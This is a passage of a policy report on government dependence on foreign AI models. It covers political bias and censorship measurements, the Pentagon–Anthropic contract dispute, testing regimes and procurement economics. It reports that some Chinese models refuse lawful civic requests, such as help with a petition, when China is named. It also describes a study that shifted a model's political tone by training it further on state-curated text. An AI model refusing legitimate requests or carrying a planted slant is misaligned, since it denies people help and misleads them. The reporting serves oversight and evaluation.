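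In the best-controlled test, Liu and colleagues wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the place names, so any difference in refusals had to come from the country named.

| The request concerns | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city but declined when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models also refused about a quarter of the requests unrelated to China, so a foreign town hall using them could be affected too. They refused most often when someone wanted to organise other people, even in support of the government.

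These figures count only open refusals in English. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political requests avoided the task without refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A ministry that counts only refusals would miss these answers. The experiment covered requests for help with political activity, which few public services receive, and comparing four models from each country cannot show that national law caused the difference.

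The language of a question can affect the answer even with American models. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine raters who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The 2026 update found a difference in the same direction in all nine newer models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

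The likely cause is training data. In one large public collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent of the Chinese part) matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. To test whether such text could have this effect, the researchers trained an open-weight Llama model further on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers were more pro-government than the original model's on nearly 80 per cent of the Chinese-language questions.

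The pattern goes beyond China. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it should concern a government that serves people in a neighbour's language. Estonia, for example, has many Russian speakers, and the researchers found the same tilt in answers to questions about Russia. The tilt could arise without the model's supplier intending it.

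The update's scoring records which of two answers is more favourable, but not how much more favourable or which is accurate, and it leaves out questions that a model refused. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looks almost even-handed between languages because its English answers about China are already very favourable. A ministry should therefore compare answers with a fixed standard as well as with each other.

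Buyl and colleagues found differences among Western suppliers too. They asked each model to describe a person and then to rate how positive the description was. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities, and American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. A ministry that switches from one American supplier to another may therefore change the political leaning of the answers it gets. The study tested models from late 2024. Its method assumes no neutral position, so it can show how far apart two models are but not which one is biased.

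### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The fourfold ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is, since even in Chinese the model repeated about one claim in eight.

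In CAISI's November 2025 test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the claims in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these numbers are not evidence of a worsening.

A dependent state should use these tests with some care. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the department's secretary announcing the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI's test counts only Chinese claims, so it cannot detect an American slant. But its results are consistent with those of the academic teams, which had no stake in promoting American AI.

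The tests may also stop when a ministry needs them. CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and on GLM-5.2 in July cover abilities, cost or security, and include no political questions. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months.

European governments have begun to test AI models with their own questions. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when the model was asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, it acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added that China supported peace. An international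 test would probably not cover everything that matters to Estonia.

### What Chinese and American rules require

China regulates content directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before public launch. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. In a campaign the following year, the regulator had companies change their data sources and strengthen their filters.

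The Measures cover services offered to the public in China, but they can also affect models used abroad. A foreign ministry that downloads a model gets any behavior it learned in training, though not the filters on the company's own website. The tests described above cannot fully distinguish the effects of training from those of filters.

Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Its best-known federal rule on model content applies to what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. It also told agencies to write contracts that make a supplier pay for removing a model that breaks the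 rule, which shifts part of the switching cost to the supplier.

This rule is much narrower than China's, and the US Constitution's protection of speech would make a general content mandate hard to impose. But a company that adjusts its model to keep its federal contracts may well sell the same model in countries whose citizens did not elect the president who set the condition.

Suppliers also change the rules themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it announced a rewrite in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version sets out five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers.

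The change may well improve the answers, but it replaces the text under which a ministry approved its assistant, without the ministry's consent. The ministry now has to find out whether "human agency" or "care", two of the five values, leads to the same answers that its lawyers checked. Broad values are also harder to check than specific instructions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best publicly documented dispute between a government and a supplier over the supplier's terms comes from the United States. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The military came to use Anthropic's Claude models widely, including on classified networks, but the two sides then came into dispute over what the contract should allow.

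Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and said, according to CBS News, that the uses Anthropic feared were already not allowed. By that account, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who had the right to rule them out. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military.

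In late February 2026, after an ultimatum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that he also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out. In early March the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

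Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that replacing the model would take minutes but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. Two weeks later, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor complained that the rival model Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Reapproving the changed systems could take months. CBS News reported that the military had meanwhile used Claude in its strikes on Iran.

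Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority found that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The six months had already passed when Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

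Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* summarises the administration's argument that a government cannot depend on a vendor that reserves the right to refuse. A foreign ministry could make the same argument with more reason. The Pentagon had several domestic suppliers to turn to and a president who could threaten the company, and it set its own six-month timetable. A small country that objected to the same terms would have none of these advantages, and its supplier could set the timetable.

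A foreign company's terms of use can also protect citizens from their own government. If the police want to monitor everybody's calls, for example, citizens may be glad that the company forbids it. A ministry should still know about such limits before it builds a service on the company's system, and should decide in public which ones it accepts.

### How a small difference becomes hard to refuse

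Lock-in also affects how many faulty answers a ministry will accept.

Suppose the asylum office produces 20,000 country summaries a year. Caseworkers have to correct 5 per cent of them, and each correction takes half an hour of work paid at 40 an hour. The corrections cost 20,000 a year. A rival model has the same price and needs no corrections, so an office that knew this at the start would choose the rival.

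Now suppose the office has already built its tool on the first model, and moving would cost 500,000, or 100,000 a year over five years. Staying is cheaper until corrections cost more than 100,000 a year, which happens when more than a quarter of the summaries need correcting. Lock-in has raised the share of faulty summaries the office will tolerate from almost nothing to 25 per cent.

The office could reach that point without making a decision. If each update adds 4 percentage points, five updates take the share from 5 to 25 per cent. Each update adds only 16,000 a year to the bill, which never looks like a reason to leave. The calculation also leaves out the errors that caseworkers miss, which fall on applicants rather than on those paying for the tool. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that an office that cannot leave has less reason to look for errors.

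### A test for each update

A ministry can limit this drift by asking the system its own set of questions and deciding before purchase what to do when the answers change.

A test set of 200 questions is enough to start with. Half can come from real enquiries, with names removed. The rest should cover the country's borders, history, minorities and neighbours, as well as moral questions that its law has settled, such as assisted dying or the physical punishment of children. Some questions should come in matched versions that differ only in the country, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. About 40 should have no political content, to show whether the model has become worse overall.

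Historians, lawyers and people from several political parties should write the test questions and agree in advance on what an acceptable answer contains. On disputed matters, an answer should state the law correctly and present the main positions fairly. Otherwise a government could use the test to make the model repeat the government's own views. Publishing old questions and results lets outsiders check for this.

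To set a baseline before signing, the ministry asks each candidate model every question ten times in each language the service uses. With 200 questions and two languages, that makes 4,000 answers per model. The ministry should test through the finished application, because the supplier's filters and its own instructions can change the answers. CAISI, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, warned that tests through the developer's service might give different results.

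Two people score a sample of 400 answers as acceptable, incomplete, evasive, refused or false, without knowing which model wrote each one. At three minutes per answer, this takes each person 20 hours. A model from a different supplier can score the rest if its scores agree with theirs on the sample. A question passes if at least nine of its ten answers are acceptable.

The ministry repeats the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and every month to catch unannounced changes. Versions from one company can differ sharply. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52 per cent of the time, while R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released the next month, did so 30 per cent of the time. The ministry should compare each rerun with both the previous version and the baseline from before purchase,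 because a comparison with the previous version alone would miss slow drift. When the supplier edits its terms or published rules, a lawyer should compare them with the ministry's list of uses.

Some questions will change from pass to fail by chance. Suppose 16 of the 200 questions changed after an update, 12 for the worse and 4 for the better. If the update made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 12 or more getting worse would be about 4%. For 11 or more, it would be about 10%. A ministry might act when this probability is below 5%. Monthly tests in two languages would then produce about one false alarm a year, so the ministry should first repeat the test.

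| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| At least two of ten answers are false on a question marked in advance as critical, such as the right to appeal | Keep the old version, or have staff check every answer, from the same day |
| More questions got worse than chance would explain | Test again with new questions within two weeks |
| The second test confirms it | Postpone the update and ask the supplier for a correction |
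| No correction within 60 days | Move the service to its fallback |

Each action needs a named official with the power to order it. Tran argues that with public technology in general, evidence of a fault helps only if it reaches someone who can require a response while a workable alternative still exists. Postponing an update helps only for a limited time, because the supplier will eventually retire the old version.

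### Whether tuning or instructions solve the problem

Suppliers and some engineers reply that a ministry can correct the model by giving it instructions, such as to follow national law and quote official guidance, or by fine-tuning it on local examples. This is a good answer for many services, because instructions cost little and an assistant given the right official text is less likely to make mistakes.

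The reply is less convincing when the model leaves out a fact. An instruction to be balanced does not supply the fact, and an official who does not know it cannot ask for it. Tests of tuned models give mixed results. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek R1's censorship passed to models trained on its answers.

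*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek described the detention of Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", while the original DeepSeek model had responded that there was no evidence such camps existed. Results vary because developers distil and tune models in different ways, on different data. A ministry therefore cannot infer a tuned model's behaviour from its base model and has to put the same 200 questions to both.

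Many products are untested. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A ministry may therefore buy a local product without knowing that it has a Chinese base, so it should ask which model the product is built on.

In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama, a few thousand documents were enough to shift the model's tone, which suggests that tuning can work. The experiment also shows how easily a contractor's choice of documents could shift the tone in a direction nobody intended.

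Tuning does not affect the other two channels. A well-tuned model that runs on the supplier's service is still subject to the supplier's terms and to orders from the supplier's government. This includes the localised versions that OpenAI offers through its country partnerships. The reply is strongest for an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines, because the ministry can correct the answers, the supplier cannot edit the model, and the licence that came with the model sets most of the terms.

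## Deciding which services to protect and what to pay

An open-weight model on a ministry's own machines avoids most of these problems, but few governments can afford to run every service that way. A ministry can decide which services to protect by ranking them on how much harm each day without the service would cause, how exposed it is to foreign pressure, and how long a replacement would take.

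### Ranking three services

Harm per day includes only the harm that staff, older software or another model could not prevent. Suppose an AI system checks 20,000 claims a day for a benefits office, and clerks could handle half of them without it. If the 10,000 delayed claims cost an average of 200 each in overtime, emergency loans and hardship, the harm is 2 million a day. Much of it falls on claimants and never appears in the office's accounts, so a ministry that looks only at its own budget will protect too little.

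Exposure to foreign pressure depends on what the service does and which model it uses. The supplier state has little reason to quarrel over housing benefit, but it may object to a war that a military planning system helps to fight. A cyber-defence team is exposed because it needs the newest models, the ones the June 2026 order covered.

An office loses service for the length of the cut or the time it takes to replace the system, whichever is shorter. If a cut lasts a year but the benefits office has a new system after four months, the office loses four months of service.

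The expected loss per year is the harm per day times the days lost times the yearly chance of a cutoff. All figures in the table are invented.

| Service | Harm per day, millions | Yearly chance of a cut | Time to replace | Days lost | Expected loss per year, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 2 | 10% | 4 months | 19 | 3.8 |
| Cyber-defence team | 1.5 | 20% | 2 months | 19 | 5.7 |
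| Military planning system | 20 in a crisis | 0.5% | 18 months | 90 | 9.0 |

The military planning system ranks first because the supplier state is most likely to withdraw it when it matters most, as Ukraine found when it lost American satellite images during its war. A ranking based on ordinary days would put it last, because planners could then manage with maps and spreadsheets. The 0.5 per cent annual chance of losing the system combines a 2 per cent chance of a crisis in any year with a 25 per cent chance that the supplier state withdraws the system during the crisis. In this scenario, the crisis lasts 90 days and no replacement arrives in time.

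The ranking depends on these guesses. If the yearly chance of a crisis were 0.5 per cent instead of 2, the military system's expected loss would fall to about 2.3 million and the system would rank last. A defence ministry may still put it first, because the expected loss leaves out lives and territory.

Some governments already sort their services in a similar way. Singapore runs public-facing, lower-risk services on the ordinary commercial cloud and keeps a minority of sensitive ones in a zone that a hyperscaler reserves for the government, according to *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (Whyman, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS.

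The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes them as keeping data in Europe, auditing and limiting foreign control, excluding foreign control, and full European development. An article on longform.social says the European Commission's assessment puts 70 per cent of public-sector work at the first level, 20 per cent at the second, 9 per cent at the third and 1 per cent at the fourth. On that count, a tenth of the work needs a supplier free of foreign control. The levels measure how much foreign control a government will accept, so a ministry still has to ask how long it could manage without each service.

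### What a fallback is worth

A 19-day outage, like the one users of Anthropic's Fable 5 had in June 2026, would cost the benefits office 38 million. If the chance of such an outage is 10 per cent a year, the expected loss is 3.8 million a year, and the office should pay no more than that for a fallback that prevents the whole loss. A fallback costing 3 million a year is worth buying if the yearly chance is above about 8 per cent (3 divided by 38).

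The 7 per cent that the earlier calculation gave for the tax office falls just short of this, so the details matter.

| Assumption | Value of the fallback at 10% risk, millions a year | Yearly risk above which 3 million is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Every cut lasts 19 days and the fallback prevents all the harm | 3.8 | 7.9% |
| The fallback takes a day to start and prevents 80% of the harm after that | 2.9 | 10.4% |
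| One cut in ten lasts until the office replaces the system after 120 days | 5.8 | 5.2% |
| Both changes together | 4.5 | 6.7% |

The third row shows why the office should use the average length of a cut, not the typical length. If nine cuts last 19 days and one lasts 120, the average is about 29 days, so one long cut in ten raises the expected loss by about half.

The sum also leaves out any harm that continues after the system returns. After 19 days, the benefits office would have 190,000 claims waiting. If the restored system can check 25,000 claims a day while 20,000 new ones arrive, it needs another 38 days to clear the backlog. For services that build up a backlog, the true loss is probably well above the sum.

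### Threats and later choices

A government may also make concessions to prevent a cut. Suppose that, in addition to the risk of a sudden cut, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the supplier state threatens one and demands a concession worth 30 million. Without a fallback, refusing would cost 38 million, so the government gives in. With the imperfect fallback in the table's second row, refusing would cost 9.2 million, so the government refuses and is at least 20.8 million better off. Given the 5 per cent chance of a threat, this saving is worth about 1 million a year. It raises the fallback's total value to 3.9 million a year, which justifies spending the 3 million.

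This gain is easy to overestimate, because a government with a fallback for only one service would still have to give in to a threat to cut off several at once. Avoiding that concession counts as a benefit only if the government protects enough of the services that such a threat would cover.

A fallback also lets a ministry postpone decisions that it cannot reverse. Suppose the invented ministry that would pay 60 million to leave its supplier will know in a year whether its government has secured a reliable agreement on access, and the chances are even. It could leave now for 60 million, or pay 10 million for a year of fallbacks and leave only if the talks fail. The expected cost of waiting is 10 million plus half of 60 million, or 40 million, which saves 20 million on average. If another year of building on the old system raised the cost of leaving to 70 million, waiting would still save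 15 million on average.

A government can lose some options by waiting too long. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Storing a copy of a model now costs little and preserves an option that a ministry might not be able to buy later.

### When every state protects itself

A fallback can make sense for one government but do damage if every government goes much further than that. Clayton and colleagues show this with a model of a service, such as a payment system, that becomes more useful as people across countries use it. One supplier state controls the service. Each country can also build a home version, which improves as people there use it more but serves nobody abroad. Governments set their rules first. The supplier state then says what it wants in return for continued access, and users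 accept or lose the service.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a country gains 100 from the shared service, 60 from a home version that everybody there uses, or 40 from a home version it has neglected. If it relies on the shared service, losing access would leave it with 40, so the supplier state can demand up to 60 to keep the service running. Governments that expect this ban the foreign service, build up their home versions and get 60 each. The supplier state ends up with nothing, and each country gets less than the 100 it could have had if nobody made threats.

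Each government has acted sensibly but ignored the effect on the others. Every country that leaves makes the shared service less useful to those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave. The economists call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The supplier state can prevent this by committing to take no more than a fifth of the service's value. Each country then keeps 80, which is better than 60, so the countries stay and the supplier state earns 20 from each. The supplier state can therefore gain from a rule that restrains only itself.

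Both results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, only one state can make threats, so countries cannot turn to a rival supplier. That state can take everything a user would lose by refusing, whereas real supplier states have to bargain and often offer rewards. The dependent countries are all alike, set their rules once, and cannot build an alternative together. In a more general version of the model, governments still tend to separate too much, but they do not necessarily cut every tie. The economists find no reason to restrict foreign purchases where one user's choice affects neither the quality nor the price that others get.

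So a ministry that buys fallbacks for a few critical services should do little harm to anyone else. A general ban on foreign clouds is much closer to the harmful case in the model, because clouds have network effects too.

The result on self-restraint also holds only if other governments believe the promise of restraint. A president can withdraw a predecessor's assurance, and CNAS (2026) warned in April that assurances from Washington would not be enough for foreign buyers of American AI.

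Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia revived its GLONASS system, China built BeiDou, and Europe, though a close US ally, built Galileo rather than rely on GPS alone. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. The money was not all wasted, since phones now combine signals from several systems.

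### What sovereignty rules cost

Estimates of the cost of reducing dependence range from a few million a year for a ministry to trillions for a continent, largely because they price different things. Whyman compares the running costs of government clouds, and the consultancy BCG's *Cloud Cover* compares list prices. Bauer and Lamprecht's *EUCS* (2023), written for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimates how draft EU cloud security rules would affect each member's economy. Lundblad's *Digital Sovereignty* (2025), published by CEPA, adds up the cost of full European independence. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports the Commission's figures for its own proposal. Xu's *EU cyber plan barring Chinese suppliers will cost US$430 billion* covers a study of the cost of excluding Chinese equipment.

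| Source | What it prices | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyman | Separate government clouds | At least 20% more for Amazon's US government cloud; 2.5 times the commercial price in Singapore | Comparison with ordinary cloud |
| BCG | Sovereign and government clouds from American companies | 10–30% more | List prices, before discounts |
| Bauer and Lamprecht | Limits on foreign ownership and headquarters, with rules on local staff and data | €537–572 billion of EU GDP a year after five years | Three assumptions about how many critical sectors the rules cover |
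| Lundblad | Full technological independence for the EU | €3.6 trillion over ten years | Rough costs of chip plants, software, services and staff, plus lost opportunities |
| Agence Europe | The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act | About €3.5 million a year for a ministry; savings of €21–61 billion over ten years for all public bodies | The Commission's impact assessment |
| Xu | Replacing Chinese suppliers | €367.8 billion over five years | KPMG study for China's chamber of commerce in the EU |

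Few governments need what Lundblad's total would buy. The total includes at least €500 billion to match American companies in cloud and AI, and another €200 billion for European versions of services such as maps, video and search. Supporters of a complete European stack ask for about €300 billion, according to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025). Even that is more than five times the roughly €55 billion the Commission proposed for digital projects in its new competitiveness fund.

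Bauer and Lamprecht's figure is more doubtful. A loss of €537 billion is about 3 per cent of the EU's GDP, while all of Britain's cloud spending is less than half a per cent of British GDP. Losing good cloud services can cost an economy more than it pays for them, but probably not that many times more. Bauer and Lamprecht's estimate is also only 6 per cent higher under the broadest rules than under the narrowest, so most of the loss must come from assumptions common to both. Whyman cites a European think tank's study of the same draft that estimated annual losses of €29 billion to €610 billion within two years. The EU has never adopted the rules.

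The other estimates have weaknesses too. The chamber of commerce that paid for the KPMG study represents companies that the rules would exclude. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and much of the saving it predicted would come from governments buying together, which they could do without favouring European suppliers. It also treated the cost of moving existing systems as "more difficult to estimate", although the invented ministry would pay 60 million for such a move.

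The price differences are more useful for a single decision. If the benefits office pays 10 million a year for its system, a 20 per cent premium is 2 million, well below the 3.8 million that full protection is worth. At Singapore's ratio the premium would be 15 million, so the office should refuse. An American company's sovereign product may also give little protection against an order from Washington, in which case even 2 million is too much.

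### Staying, leaving or pooling

Whyman's main argument for staying with foreign providers is that separate clouds offer less for more money. Singapore's opened with about 20 major services, while leading commercial clouds have more than 200 groups of services. Germany's car industry association objected to the draft EU rules because it found that European alternatives did not meet its needs. Whyman also argues that sovereign clouds are no more secure technically, and that a foreign cloud can sometimes be the safest place for a government's data. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine dropped its rules requiring data to stay in the country and moved abroad ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities and other bodies.

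Ukraine has experienced both the benefit and the risk of relying on foreign technology. Foreign cloud services protected its records from Russian attack, but three years later Washington cut off its access to satellite images. A state that fears invasion more than being cut off by a supplier may reasonably accept that risk to protect its records.

The case for foreign systems is even stronger in cyber defence, because a team with a weaker model may miss flaws that attackers can find. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, and argue that a government short of money gets more protection from fixing these than from training its own model.

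The first argument for independence is that the United States, the supplier state, does not accept such dependence for itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs US national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Independence is also getting cheaper for governments that can accept an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They estimate that domestic machines to run models for government cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. One training run for a leading model will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

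Supporters of independence often say it would also create jobs and keep profits at home. The Centre for European Reform (2026) separates this aim from managing risk, and a ministry should do the same. If a national cloud costs an extra 10 million a year and prevents an expected loss of 4 million a year, the other 6 million is spending on industrial policy. That spending may be worthwhile, but the government should compare it with other ways of creating jobs.

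Allies can share the cost of an alternative, which is a middle option between staying and leaving. Suppose the benefits office's fallback costs 3 million, with 2 million for engineers, testing and a tuned model, and 1 million for machines. If four countries split the 2 million and each buys its own machines, each pays 1.5 million, and the fallback becomes worthwhile at a yearly risk of about 4 per cent instead of 8. One of the assumptions behind the over-protection result also no longer holds, because an alternative that several countries use gains some of the advantages of scale.

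The machines are harder to share. An order like the one in June 2026 would affect all four countries at once, and a centre with room for one country's work could give each only a quarter of what it needs. Sharing machines works better against a cutoff aimed at a single country.

The EU is planning shared AI computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India. Both projects still use imported chips. Estonia and Monaco keep backups of state data in Luxembourg and retain legal control over them.

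Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that a country should use more foreign technology until the extra benefit no longer exceeds the extra exposure. In their model, the benefit grows more slowly as use increases while the exposure grows steadily, so the best choice often lies between isolation and complete openness. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to calculate that point for a real country.

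Pooling also creates dependence, because the country that hosts a shared centre could serve its own ministries first in a crisis. The members should agree in advance on each country's share of the machines.

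## Buying without giving up later choices

Shared computing centres take years to build, and most ministries will keep signing contracts with foreign suppliers in the meantime. How they buy affects how much it will cost them to leave. A supplier competing for a contract may agree to cap its prices or help with a later move, but it has little reason to agree to either once the ministry's services run on its system.

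### Before the tender

A ministry's bargaining position is strongest before it chooses a supplier. It can use this time to estimate what leaving each likely supplier would cost, write the questions it will use to test models, and work out what it would do if it bought nothing. It should keep the switching-cost estimates confidential, because a supplier that knew them could work out how far to raise its price later.

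Many purchases begin with a trial, and a long trial can settle the choice before the tender opens. After six months, staff have stored their projects in one product and learned how to phrase requests for it, so choosing any rival would disrupt their work. A ministry can keep its choice open by giving the trial an end date, limiting the number of users and keeping live case files out of it. It should also get the price after the trial in writing before the trial starts.

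### Offers of a dollar or less

The best-documented offers of this kind went to the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies through a programme called OneGov, offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). Within two months it had also arranged Anthropic's Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for $0.47 and xAI's Grok for $0.42. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months for some agencies, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*.

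FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported in August that about 3.4 million people had access through these offers. Three of the offers would end on 30 September, and GSA had not announced what would follow. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She noted that federal purchasing rules already caution against sellers who start with below-cost prices. Batycka's *Three Times the US Government Already Failed at Tech* summarises a ProPublica investigation, which concluded that earlier free or cheap technology deals had locked agencies in.

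GSA (2026) announced new terms for ChatGPT on 10 September. Claude got an extra month at the old price before a new deal replaced it (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its offer twice (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

| Product | Opening offer | What followed | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
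| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage prices until 31 December 2028 | 20 days before the offer ended |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage prices | 4 days before the extended offer ended |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | The same offer until 28 February 2027 | 2 days after the extended offer ended |

The price of two of the three products therefore went from almost nothing to 50 or 60 per cent of the usual rate. This is a mild example of the pattern of low opening prices. Neither new deal has a minimum spend, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI waived its monthly fee of $15 per user. Nobody has published what agencies now pay in total, so it is too early to know whether they lost by accepting the first offer.

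The new bills are also harder to predict. Agencies now pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so an agency that triples its use at half price pays 50% more than its old use would have cost at full price. The supplier also sets the list price to which the discount applies. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) notes that the deal includes most-favoured pricing, which normally means that no comparable customer pays less. A supplier could still raise the price for everybody.

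GSA credits its AI offers with about $1.4 billion in savings for 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If it measured the savings against list prices, which seems likely, each employee's access would have cost roughly $400 without the offers. A ministry in another country that accepts a similar trial should budget for a similar cost per employee in later years. It should also expect less generous terms at renewal, since few customers are as large as the US government, and the US government could cut off a foreign customer's access but wouldn't cut off its own.

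### Comparing bids over eight years

Suppose switching suppliers would cost the hypothetical ministry 60 million, the earlier estimate that included rewriting code and running the old and new systems in parallel. The ministry receives two bids. One supplier offers the competitive price of 40 million a year, fixed for eight years. The other charges 20 million a year for three years and promises nothing after that.

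From the fourth year, the second supplier can charge the competitive price plus a fifth of the 60 million, or 52 million a year for five years. The ministry pays 60 million and then 260 million, the same 320 million in total that it would have paid the first supplier.

The second bid's early discount offsets its later mark-up, so the two bids cost the same in payments to suppliers. Counting interest, the second is slightly cheaper because more of its bill comes late. But the discount does not compensate the ministry for any political demands from the supplier state. If the first supplier is under a different and friendlier government, its bid is better, and the ministry could sensibly pay it 42 million a year if the extra 2 million removed a larger expected loss.

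The second bid also shifts 60 million of cost from the government that signs to later governments. A minister balancing this year's budget may find that attractive, so the finance ministry should see the eight-year total before anyone signs.

| Situation | Years 1–3, millions | Years 4–8, millions | Total, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 40 million a year | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Low price first, switching cost stays at 60 million | 60 | 260 | 320 |
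| Low price first, switching cost grows to 90 million | 60 | 290 | 350 |
| Low price first, ministry cuts switching cost to 30 million | 60 | 230 | 290 |

The last two rows matter most in practice. The supplier sets the discount on the first day, but the size of the mark-up depends on how much the ministry has tied itself to the system by the fourth year. A ministry that builds carelessly pays 30 million more than under the fixed price, and one that keeps its systems easy to move pays 30 million less.

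A cap on later prices removes this gamble, but the ministry usually pays more at the start. A bidder that can charge no more than 44 million a year in the last five years would have to charge about 33 million a year in the first three to earn the same 320 million.

The price cap has to cover everything the ministry will need. Farrell and Klemperer compare locked-in buyers with shoppers who see some prices advertised and learn the rest in the shop, where the unadvertised prices tend to be high. If a tender fixes the price of the model but not of storage, support or extra users, bidders can underprice the model and make up the difference on the rest. The ministry can avoid this by describing a year's work, such as two million questions from taxpayers and 300,000 translated pages, and asking each bidder to price all of it for eight years.

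### What to ask bidders to build

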